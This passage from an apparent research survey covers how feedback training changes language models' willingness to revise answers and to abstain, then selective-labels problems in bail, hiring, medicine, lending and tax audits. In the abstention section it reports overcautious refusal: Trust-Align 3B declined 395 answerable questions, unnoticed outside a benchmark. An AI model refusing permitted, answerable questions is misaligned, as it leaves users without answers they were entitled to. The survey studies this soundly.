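| Qwen3-8B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Single answers | 22.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
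| Gemma-2 9B | Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% |

Without special training, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B both gave in too easily when challenged. On nine benchmarks, SCoRe raised accuracy after a challenge from 50.0% to 53.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 19.9% to 31.5% for Gemma-2 9B. But Qwen3-8B still abandoned correct answers about as often as before. SCoRe's training contains no opposing arguments, so models don't practice judging them.

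In Self-Disagreement, the model answers, argues against its own answer, decides whether the argument is right, and answers again. An automatic check scores both answers and the decision. The argument itself earns no reward, so the model can't increase its reward by arguing weakly. Every rollout must include a challenge, so the training data keeps giving the model a chance to revise, even if the policy would not challenge its answers unprompted.

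The method improved decisions on average but made Qwen3-8B much harder to correct when it was wrong. The model accepted 84.0% of valid corrections before training and 58.3% after (last column). Quadrupling the penalty for rejecting a valid challenge raised this only to 64.8%, and the model then kept fewer of its right answers.

*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave fewer different answers over several turns after reinforcement learning on single answers. When one such model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in nearly 70% of cases. The difference from the results above probably lies in the feedback. A challenger supplies a new answer that the model can adopt, but after "try again" the model has to produce one itself, so a model that is easy to persuade can still be poor at finding its own mistakes.

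### Training and "I don't know"

Admitting uncertainty also helps people catch errors, because the user then knows to check elsewhere. Automatic grading can discourage it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". If every training problem has an answer, the model never sees a case where declining is correct.

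*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of training better than comparing finished models does. After training, all four declined to answer unanswerable questions much less often. For such questions, the paper also proposes a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any attempt at an answer.

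*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested checkpoints from successive training stages of Tülu, an open model. Supervised training and DPO mostly made the model better at declining questions it couldn't answer, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks then made it worse. On questions that lacked necessary context, the type closest to our ambiguous football question, the sharp drop came earlier, during supervised training. The paper suggests this happened because the training data contained too few such questions. As with CIGAsk, a model can lose a useful response before training uses any reward.

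Other training has the opposite effect. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when an image lacks the necessary evidence. After supervised training or a preference method called ORPO, three models declined in 84% to 95% of cases in one test. With DPO, one of them declined in 89% of cases and the other two in 40% and 31%. The direction and size of the change depend on the data, the method and the model, so feedback training does not always remove expressions of uncertainty.

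*DeclineCraft* (2026) concludes that training models to abstain makes them refuse more questions and attempt fewer, without making them better at telling answerable questions from those they should decline. It tested the 3-billion-parameter model from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which had learned to decline first from a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable examples and then through GRPO. The model declined 87.7% of the questions it should have declined and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, declined equally well and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions.

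When a model abstains too often, the resulting mistakes can also be hard to detect. Another model in that test, Trust-Align 3B, declined 395 answerable questions. The model it was trained from had answered 43.2% of them, about 170, correctly. The benchmark could count these refusals as errors because it specified which questions were answerable. In ordinary use, a refusal leaves no answer to score, so nobody would have learned that the original model could answer those 170 questions.

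## Studies of past decisions whose outcomes were never seen

A court never learns whether the defendants it detained would have returned for trial, and it has no benchmark like the one that revealed Trust-Align 3B's mistaken refusals. Researchers usually can't rerun such decisions, so they try to reconstruct the missing outcomes from the records.

### What the records leave open

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized this problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises when doctors order a definitive test for only some patients and researchers then use those patients to judge the accuracy of another test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

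Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, define the problem with five quantities:

- X is what the records contain about a case.
- U is what the decision-maker noticed but the records omit.
- D is the decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- Y* is the outcome that would follow a yes.
- Y is the recorded outcome, which equals Y* if D = 1 and is missing if D = 0.

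A bank wants to know how often a model is wrong about Y* across all applicants, but it can calculate this only for the applicants it accepted (D = 1). Suppose the bank accepted 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the model was right about 540 of them. The model predicts that all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. The last two columns show how many of its predictions are right in two possible worlds.

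| Applicants | Number | If 80% of the refused would default | If 20% of the refused would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| Refused | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 620 (62%) |

The bank's records are the same in both worlds, and in them the model is right about 90% of the applicants it approved. Without an assumption about the refused applicants, its overall accuracy could be anything from 54% to 94%. That range is 40 percentage points wide because the bank refused 40% of applicants, so it would be just as wide with a million applicants. Real credit models have this problem too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

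### Hidden information and missing overlap

Records of past decisions can mislead even if every kind of person is sometimes approved. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but in court half of them seem calm and half seem agitated. The judge releases 80% of the calm defendants and 20% of the agitated ones. If released, 10% of the calm defendants and 40% of the agitated ones would fail, meaning they would miss a court date or commit a new crime. Of the 50 defendants the judge releases, 8 (16%) fail. If the judge released all 100, 25% would fail.

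If the court recorded how defendants behaved, researchers could correct the estimate with inverse probability weighting, which weights each released person by 1 divided by their probability of release. A calm defendant then counts as 1.25 people and an agitated one as 5, so the four failures in each group become 5 and 20, and the estimate is the correct 25%. Without that record, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

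Complete records do not help if some kinds of people never get a favorable decision, a problem called lack of overlap. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release none of them, there are no outcomes to weight. If judges release 1 in 200, that person has to represent all 200, and the estimate depends almost entirely on what that person does.

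De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such gaps should be expected. Decision-makers refuse most consistently when they feel most certain, so the cases they find easiest to refuse never enter the data. A model trained on the remaining cases can only extrapolate to the missing ones.

Exact estimates require two conditions: labels must be missing at random among people with the same records, and everyone must have had some minimum chance of receiving a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates under these assumptions, but only a range of possible answers when judges see more than the records contain.

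### Lenient and strict judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who appeared, the algorithm ranks the first as riskier about 71% of the time. That figure covers only people whom judges released, so it can't show whether the algorithm would make better decisions than the judges.

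A comparison also has to weigh crime against detention. In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues use, each failure does harm a and each detention does harm b, so a judge should release anyone whose risk is below b/a. If a failure is five times as harmful as a detention, the cutoff is 20%. Judges may disagree about these harms, but if the algorithm detains exactly as many people as the judge does, the better policy is the one with fewer failures, whatever the values of a and b.

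Suppose a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail. An algorithm would also detain ten people, but a different ten. The judge released those ten and 6 of them failed, so the algorithm would have prevented 6 failures. It would also have released the ten the judge detained, and nobody knows how many of them would have failed. The algorithm's net effect is therefore between 6 fewer failures and 4 more.

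To avoid this gap, Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which relies on differences in judges' leniency. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that a lenient and a strict judge see similar defendants. Researchers start with the people the lenient judge released, then count those the algorithm rates riskiest as detained until the release rate matches the strict judge's.

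| Who decides | Released, per 100 defendants | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm detains ten more | 80 | 12 |

Every number in the table comes from people whom a judge released. The strict judge's 10 additional detentions prevented 4 failures, and the algorithm's 10 would have prevented 6. Using this approach, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues found that algorithms can outperform some judges.

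Even with random assignment, some of the improvement from 14 failures to 12 may be due to the lenient judge rather than the algorithm. That judge chose the first ten people to detain, perhaps using signs that the records omit, and lenient judges may be better than strict ones at reading those signs. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore assume that, among defendants with the same records, judges who release the same share are equally good at using unrecorded information. They also consider a weaker version that requires this only at the lenient judge's own release rates.

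Contraction can show what happens if a lenient judge becomes stricter, but it can't show what would happen if the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained were released. In the study's best-known simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to about 42% without more crime. These policies release some people whom judges detained, so researchers had to estimate those people's behavior from released defendants with similar records. In the example where ten defendants are swapped, the algorithm still does better than the judge if fewer than 6 of the ten it releases would fail. The judge's hidden information would have to be quite good to reverse that result, but the data can't rule that out.

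### From several judges to a range

Chen and colleagues work out what several decision-makers can reveal in general. They treat the assignment of a judge as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. For two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

failure rate = (18 − 14) / (90 − 80) = 40%

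If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, this is the failure rate of the ten defendants they disagree on. The formula gives the rate for all defendants only if, among people with the same records, the judge's influence on release is unrelated to hidden risk.

That assumption is false here. The lenient judge released 90 people and 18 failed, so the overall failure rate could be at most 28%, even if all ten detained defendants would also have failed. The formula gives 40% because judges disagree mostly about people whose risk is above average, as one would expect. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions needed for exact estimates as overly strong.

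They therefore also derive ranges that do not need this assumption. The lenient judge's records put the overall failure rate between 18% and 28%, and the strict judge's put it between 14% and 34%. Since both judges see similar defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges, so the strict judge's range does not narrow the estimate beyond 18% to 28%. Combining judges helps when they are lenient toward different people. If one judge's records gave a range of 20% to 50% and another's gave 35% to 60%, only 35% to 50% would remain. One can then train a classifier to limit the damage in the worst case within the range.

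### Who gets a job interview

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studies 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters read each résumé and rejected 95% of applicants without an interview. The company hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers knew every applicant's background, but they could not see whether the company would have hired the applicants rejected without an interview.

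Many companies train a screening model once and keep using it. Li and colleagues instead compared two models that keep learning. Both began with the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and both updated after every 100 new applicants. The greedy model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model used upper confidence bounds, as some bandit learners do:

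score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. Suppose the only characteristic is whether an applicant studied theater, and 5% of the 2,617 people in the data did. The bonus is then about 0.17 for theater graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. A theater graduate with a predicted chance of 10% would get an interview before another applicant with a predicted chance of 25%.

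The researchers used inverse probability weighting to estimate how many of each model's choices the company would have hired. If an applicant had a 10% chance of an interview and got one, the outcome of that interview represents ten similar applicants. The table shows the results for 2018 and early 2019, with each method choosing the same number of people.

| Who chooses | Hired after an interview | Black or Hispanic, among those chosen | Women, among those chosen |
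|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Greedy model | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% | 38% |

The demographic figures need no correction, because the company recorded demographics for all applicants. The hiring rates for the models, however, depend on the assumption that recruiters did not use hidden information. This is more plausible for recruiters than for judges, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the software reduced each résumé to a standard set of fields.

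Li and colleagues also tested the assumption, using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency granted 50% more interviews than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot good applicants from unrecorded details, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, since they had passed a higher bar, but they did no better.

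Two other comparisons also favored the models over the recruiters. One covered only applicants who had been interviewed. When the greedy model and a statistical imitation of the recruiters disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of the applicants the model rated higher and 5% to 8% of those the imitation rated higher. The other comparison covered applicants who were interviewed only because their recruiter was lenient. Among them, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to be Black or Hispanic when the exploring model did the scoring, but less likely when the greedy model did.

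The evidence for overlap is weaker. Every applicant the models chose had an estimated chance of an interview above zero, with no cluster near zero. But the estimates come from a logistic regression, which never gives a probability of exactly zero. If recruiters always rejected applicants with some unusual combination of characteristics, the regression could still assign those applicants a small positive chance based on other people who shared some of those characteristics.

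The study also provides little evidence about whether exploration corrects mistakes. When a model chose someone whom recruiters had rejected, it had no outcome to learn from. If it selected 50 theater graduates and recruiters had interviewed only 5 of them, it could learn from only those 5. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months, and the two models' estimated hiring rates did not differ significantly over time.

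They therefore simulated a change in which one group of applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired all of them. When the improving group was Black applicants, the exploring model soon began choosing more of them, partly because of the bonus and then because of their results. The greedy model took considerably longer but eventually caught up. Its choice of Black applicants had become rare but not extinguished, in the terms used for language models, so it still received some evidence of the change.

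More diverse choices do not guarantee useful exploration. One version of the greedy model had to match the demographic mix of the applicant pool within each group of 100 applicants, and only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. It had to pick a fixed number from each group at fixed times, while the exploring model could wait for promising candidates. The people the exploring model chose were still fairly diverse when it could not see race, ethnicity or gender, and 14% of them were Black or Hispanic.

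All the hiring rates measure what the company's managers decided. If interviewers undervalue some applicants, both models will learn to do the same, and more interviews won't reveal the error. Job performance would be a better test, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

### When all the experts agree

Comparing decision-makers only helps with cases on which they disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, reassigning the case changes nothing. In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling this gap by treating the experts' agreement as information about the missing outcome.

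The method first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If the predicted probability of a yes is below a small threshold, such as 5%, the method assigns the case the outcome that the experts presumably expected. For example, a defendant whom nearly every judge would detain gets the label "would fail". A second model then learns from these labels and the real outcomes.

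The researchers tried this on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide whether to investigate, and when they do, the records include whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Adding labels made little difference to the overall results, because there were few types of call that workers almost always dismissed.

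The effect was much clearer with partly artificial data, in which the researchers made the workers' confident dismissals correct. A model trained only on investigated calls overestimated the risk of many calls that workers had rightly dismissed, and its scores on investigated calls did not reveal the problem. This shows that the method can pass on what experts know, but not that confident experts are usually right, because the researchers built that into the data.

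If experts all make the same mistake, the method treats it as a correct label. Suppose no recruiter at a company ever interviews people with a five-year career gap, although the company would hire 30% of them after an interview. Given 1,000 such applicants, the method labels all of them "would not be hired", and 300 of those labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels will learn to reject everyone with such a gap. If the company tests the model against the same labels, the model will appear to be right about all 1,000 applicants. The company will then see even less reason to interview any of them.

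Without the added labels, the model's predictions for applicants with career gaps would have been based on applicants without them. Those predictions could also have been wrong, but the company would at least have known that it had no results for applicants with gaps.

Records usually contain one expert's decision per case, so what looks like agreement may come from a single person who handles most cases of that type. To address this, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction, and treats experts as consistent only if the prediction draws on several of them. In the hotline data, this helped identify cases that call workers considered risky but that did not lead to a child's removal from home.

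Several experts can still share a false belief. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the observed data alone cannot show whether experts who agree are right. They suggest checking whether the decisions experts are inferred to agree on treat demographic groups differently, but they do not consider this check conclusive. In the career-gap example, it might show no difference, since people with career gaps can belong to any group.

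### Forecasts that end treatment

Doctors face a more serious version of the problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If the doctors expect no meaningful recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the death seems to confirm the forecast whether or not it was right. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A model that predicts death for all such patients can be performatively stable, because using it produces data that fit its predictions.

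In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Some died after doctors withdrew life support, and others had a second cardiac arrest or multiple organ failure that cut their treatment short. The records alone therefore narrow the whole group's recovery rate only to a range 57 percentage points wide.

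Some earlier models treated all these patients as if they could not have recovered. Shen and colleagues explain that such a model mostly learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. If doctors give up early on patients with a particular test result, the model will learn that this result predicts death, and its forecasts could encourage other doctors to give up too.

Researchers can instead look at similar patients whose treatment continued. Suppose 100 patients have the same poor test result. Doctors withdraw life support from 80, all of whom die, and continue treating 20, of whom 5 recover. If the 80 had the same chance of recovery as the 20, 25% of them, or 20 people, would have recovered with more treatment.

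But doctors may have continued treatment because these 20 patients showed small signs of improvement that nobody wrote down. If the other 80 had only a 5% chance, continuing would have saved 4 of them instead of 20. Matching patients by age, test results and other recorded factors reduces this confounding, but it cannot remove differences that doctors saw and did not record. Researchers have used matched comparisons and other statistical methods to study the bias from withdrawing life support. Shen and colleagues consider this work important, but they note that it cannot establish what would have happened to patients whose treatment stopped. These methods require assumptions that are hard to defend when the decision to stop depends on the judgments that the model is supposed to improve.

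Doctors and hospitals vary in how readily they withdraw treatment, but comparing lenient and strict ones works less well than it does for judges. A judge affects whether the court sees defendants' behavior mainly by deciding whether to release them, but a hospital that continues treatment longer may also provide better care. Higher survival there could come from the better care, the longer treatment or both. Hospitals also do not receive their patients at random.

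Shen and colleagues instead used clinical experts' judgment. Three to five experts independently reviewed each patient whose outcome was unknown and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more likely than not. The researchers used these estimates as imperfect labels and kept them separate from real outcomes when testing their models.

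Models that were about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities of recovery to patients with unknown outcomes. Two models can rank patients in the same order but give them different probabilities. For example, one might give two patients a 1% and a 2% chance of recovery, while another gives them 10% and 20%. Only the lower estimates might lead a family to consider ending treatment, but a developer who checked only the ranking would have no reason to prefer either model.

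Bringing the researchers' model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. This does not show which version is better for patients whose treatment was withdrawn, because nobody knows whether the experts were right about them. Asking experts is better than assuming that none of these patients could have recovered, since an expert can say that a patient who died had a 20% chance. But experts' expectations come partly from experience with patients whose treatment stopped early. If that experience made all of them too pessimistic, averaging several opinions would preserve the error, much as it would for the recruiters who never interview people with career gaps.

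### When nobody has tried the alternative

Suppose that 2% of a court's defendants belong to a group that no judge has ever released. Their missing outcomes widen the range of possible values for the overall failure rate by only 2 percentage points, so an evaluation of the whole court can still be fairly precise. But the failure rate within that group could be anything from 0% to 100%. More cases, better records and additional judges do not narrow that range if no judge releases anyone in the group.

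Researchers can narrow the range of possible outcomes for a group only by using information or assumptions from outside its own records. They can assume that outcomes change gradually between similar people, as Valdrighi and colleagues did for borrowers, or they can ask experts. They can also use data from another jurisdiction that released similar defendants, though its courts, police and population may differ. These approaches can give different answers, and researchers cannot tell from the original records which one is right.

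The remaining option is to collect new outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) provides a way to choose which ones to collect when estimating the average loss in the worst share of cases. It ranks cases by how much uncertainty observing each outcome would remove per unit of cost. A bank could use this ranking to choose which refused applicants to lend to, or it could audit a random sample of them. A hospital can't find out what would have happened to patients who have already died, but it can continue treatment longer for future patients with the same poor prognosis.

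## Randomized decisions and audits that bring the missing behavior back

A bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject and see whether they repay. In this method, called forced exploration, the decision-maker sets a small probability of taking an action it would normally avoid and records that probability for every case. Researchers who reweight the past decisions of judges or recruiters have to estimate these probabilities, and hidden information can make the estimates wrong. When a computer picks the exceptions at random, the bank knows the probabilities exactly, and nothing a loan officer noticed about an applicant can affect the choice.

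### Weighting the exceptions

Let p be the probability that a case gets a yes. D is 1 if it gets one and 0 if not, and Y is the outcome that would follow a yes. For n cases, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the average outcome is

estimate = (1/n) × sum of (D × Y / p)

If the bank approves an applicant with probability p, that case contributes the outcome Y divided by p when approved and zero otherwise, so its average contribution is Y, as if the bank had approved everyone.

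In the previous section's example, a bank's model was right about 540 of the 600 accepted applicants and predicted that all 400 refused applicants would default. Suppose the bank lends to each of the 400 with a probability of 5%, makes 20 such loans, and sees 8 defaults. Each default counts as 1/0.05 = 20 applicants, so an estimated 160 of the 400 would default. The model's estimated accuracy is then (540 + 160)/1,000 = 70%. The standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is 5.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 81%, narrower than the range of 54% to 94% that was possible from the records alone.

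The estimate becomes less reliable as p shrinks:

standard error = √(default rate × (1 − p) / (p × n))

The table applies this to 10,000 refused applicants, 40% of whom would default.

| Probability of a loan | Expected loans | Standard error of the default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 500 | 2.8 points |
| 1% | 100 | 6.3 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63 points |

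At 0.01%, there is a 37% chance that the bank makes no such loan and estimates a default rate of 0%. If it makes one loan and that borrower defaults, the estimate is 100%. If the probability is zero, the formula divides by zero. Leaving those applicants out of the sum avoids the division but counts them as if none would default, and this error does not shrink with more applicants.

Part of the noise arises because the number of loans varies by chance. If every refused applicant has the same probability of getting a loan, the bank can divide the defaults by the number of loans it actually made. At a probability of 5%, this lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.1 points. But an error that takes at least 11 tries to detect, like the larger one in the bandit example, still requires about 220 refused applicants.

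### Lending with and without a strict cutoff

Without such exceptions, retraining may never correct a cutoff that is too strict. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* for learning algorithms with "non-exploring" updates, which change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If everyone the lender accepted repaid, as its model predicted, the training data contain no errors, so the algorithm keeps the cutoff and the lender goes on refusing the same kinds of applicants. This can continue forever, even if a lower cutoff would be more profitable.

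The researchers also used FICO credit scores to simulate a new lender that breaks even if borrowers repay 70% of its loans. The lender first accepted only applicants above an initial cutoff, trained a model on their repayments, and then lent to everyone the model gave more than a 70% chance of repaying. Initial cutoffs of 650 or higher led to essentially useless rules, no matter how much data the lender collected, while lower cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules. The useless rules accepted the simulation's two racial groups at equal rates, so someone checking fairness by those rates alone would have found nothing wrong.

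Starting with a lower cutoff does not solve the problem in general, because any fixed cutoff leaves some applicants whose outcomes the lender never sees. Kilbertus and colleagues instead recommend exploring policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They prove that data from such a policy are enough to learn a rule arbitrarily close to the best one. The lender could also explore on a fixed schedule instead of at random, for example by accepting every fiftieth applicant it would otherwise refuse, as long as the order of applications is unrelated to repayment. Exploration does not require turning away promising applicants, since one of the proposed policies always accepts people the model expects to repay and randomizes only among the others.

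Wei points out that this analysis does not count a lender's losses while it learns. If a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, the 20 random loans in the example lose $2,000 in total. The bank learns from them that about 60% of refused applicants would repay. That is below the 70% it needs to break even, so refusing them was probably right on average. Some of them may still be good customers, but finding a profitable subgroup would take many more than 20 loans.

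Neither this FICO simulation nor the one by Valdrighi and colleagues shows how much a real lender would lose, or how people would behave if they knew that a few applicants who would normally be refused get loans.

### Random audits by tax authorities

Tax authorities have audited some people at random for years. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, chooses most of the returns it audits because it expects to find a problem. It also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, checking almost every line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the IRS uses the random audits, not the targeted ones, to estimate how much income individuals misreport and to train a model that picks suspicious returns. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts taxes not paid on time at $496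 billion a year for 2014 to 2016.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one program could both collect money and keep the estimate accurate. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the result for every return. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every method began with two years of random audits and received its results a year late. The table shows averages over 20 runs. Bias is the average error in the estimated underpayment per return, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across runs.

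| Selection method | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy plus some random audits, estimate from the random ones | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
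| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Greedy selection found the most money, although its lead over the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. Its model's estimate of the average return had a 16% bias, which fell to 6% when about a tenth of the audits were chosen at random. An estimate based only on the random audits is unbiased in theory, but it is very noisy because there are only about 60 of them a year.

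Henderson and colleagues propose Adaptive Bin Sampling, which groups returns by predicted underpayment, chooses high-risk groups more often, and picks returns at random within each group. Every return then has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so inverse-probability weights remove the bias. The version in the table found 3.2 times as much money as random auditing, with 1.7 times the spread.

The two years of random audits at the start probably helped greedy selection. Tax returns also vary so much that many of the ones it picked turned out like those in a random sample, so it explored somewhat by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this may not be enough with a larger population and budget.

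Random audits can also show what targeted ones miss. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS does not record race, but the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods and found that the agency had audited an estimated 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants for 2014 returns. The targeted audits could not show whether a different selection rule would have worked better, because nobody knew what was wrong with the returns the agency had passed over. So the researchers used data from nearly 72,000 random audits to calculate whom other rules would have selected.

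| What the rule looks for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The actual audit rates resemble those of a rule that selects returns for overclaimed credits, which was the stated goal of the main audit program for these taxpayers. Selecting returns by predicted total underpayment would reverse the disparity, and audits would find $10,164 per return, compared with $5,952 when selecting by predicted overclaims. Much of the difference is business income that claimants did not report, sometimes so much that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit. An audit that only checks whether a claimant's children qualify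 would not find that income.

Elzayn and colleagues describe the focus on credits as a policy decision, so it was not simply a model error. It also kept costs down, because auditing a return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other returns in this group. Under the rule based on total underpayment, the same number of audits would cost nearly ten times as much.

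A randomized experiment in Denmark shows that tax audits should focus on income that only the taxpayer reports. In the experiment, described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers received a thorough audit. The evasion rate was 37% for self-reported income and 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports. Third parties report about 95% of all income, so an audit that gives equal attention to every krone will spend most of its effort where evasion is rarest.

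Random selection removes bias in who gets audited, but examiners still miss some underpayment, even in thorough audits. GAO explains that the IRS adjusts the results of its random audits to account for this undetected noncompliance.

### Who bears the cost

More than half of the random audits in the replay found less than $200, and each of these burdens someone who did little or nothing wrong. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of the poorest taxpayers during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. Asking for consent would defeat the purpose, because people with something to hide would refuse. Random tax audits therefore need another justification, such as a legal mandate and an equal chance of selection for people in similar circumstances. The agency can also reduce the harm, for example by paying refunds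 while it checks.

A loan to a randomly chosen applicant is easier to defend because the applicant asked for it and the bank bears most of the financial risk. But a default damages the borrower's credit record, so the bank should explain to applicants how it chose them and let them decline. If many decline, the results will cover only people willing to borrow on those terms.

Randomization is harder to justify in bail decisions because releasing defendants at random endangers people who never agreed to the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues give releasing defendants by coin flip as an example of unethical randomization, and they call for a broader discussion of randomness in criminal justice. Detaining people whom a judge would have released is worse, since it takes away their freedom to produce data. Courts can often learn about borderline defendants without doing either, because judges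 already disagree about them and many courts assign cases at random. If every judge would detain a defendant, a court may have to accept never knowing whether that person would have committed a new crime if released.

A hospital could not justify withdrawing life support at random. It could continue treatment longer than usual for some patients if the doctors are unsure and the family agrees, although this might only prolong suffering. Randomization is indefensible when it exposes people to severe, irreversible harm they have no chance to refuse.

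An unnecessary clarifying question takes a user a few seconds to answer, so a developer can reasonably have an assistant ask a clarifying question in 1% of the ambiguous conversations where it would normally answer directly. Deliberately giving a user a disfavored answer about a drug dose would be much harder to defend. In such cases, raters can judge the disfavored responses without any user receiving them.

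### Rating responses from other sources

Raters can also judge responses from sources other than the current model, such as an earlier checkpoint, another model or a person. For each of 300 ambiguous requests, a developer could collect the current assistant's answer, a clarifying question from an earlier checkpoint, and a clarifying question that a person wrote. Raters would see all three in random order without knowing their sources. They would also see the user's reply and the assistant's next turn.

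With such ratings, off-policy evaluation can estimate how an assistant would score if it used these responses in different proportions:

estimated score = average of (probability under the new policy / probability under the source) × score

Suppose half of the rated responses are questions, with an average score of 0.8, and half are direct answers, with an average of 0.6. To evaluate an assistant that asks 10% of the time, the developer gives each question a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each answer a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 = 0.62. An assistant that always asked would score 0.8. If all the ratings came from an assistant that asks once in 200,000 cases, evaluating the assistant that asks 10% of the time would require a weight of 20,000 for each question, and the ratings would probably include no questions.

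Earlier checkpoints may still show behaviors that training removed, including ones the developer would not have thought to look for. *AbstentionBench* used checkpoints to trace when a model got worse at declining questions. Responses from people can supply behaviors that no checkpoint had.

Shaikh and colleagues compared how often people and models use a behavior. Such a comparison can show that the behavior is missing from models, but not that users would be better off with it. Showing a benefit requires raters to judge the responses. Even if they rate a person's question highly, the assistant's own questions might not be as good.

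### Getting the model to produce the behavior again

An audit can show that questions are worth 0.8 without changing what the assistant does. If the developer then corrects the reward model and resumes ordinary training with an assistant that asks once in 200,000 cases, only about one in 25,000 groups of eight responses will contain a question. If demonstrations first raise the rate to 5%, about a third of groups will contain one, and the corrected reward can reinforce it.

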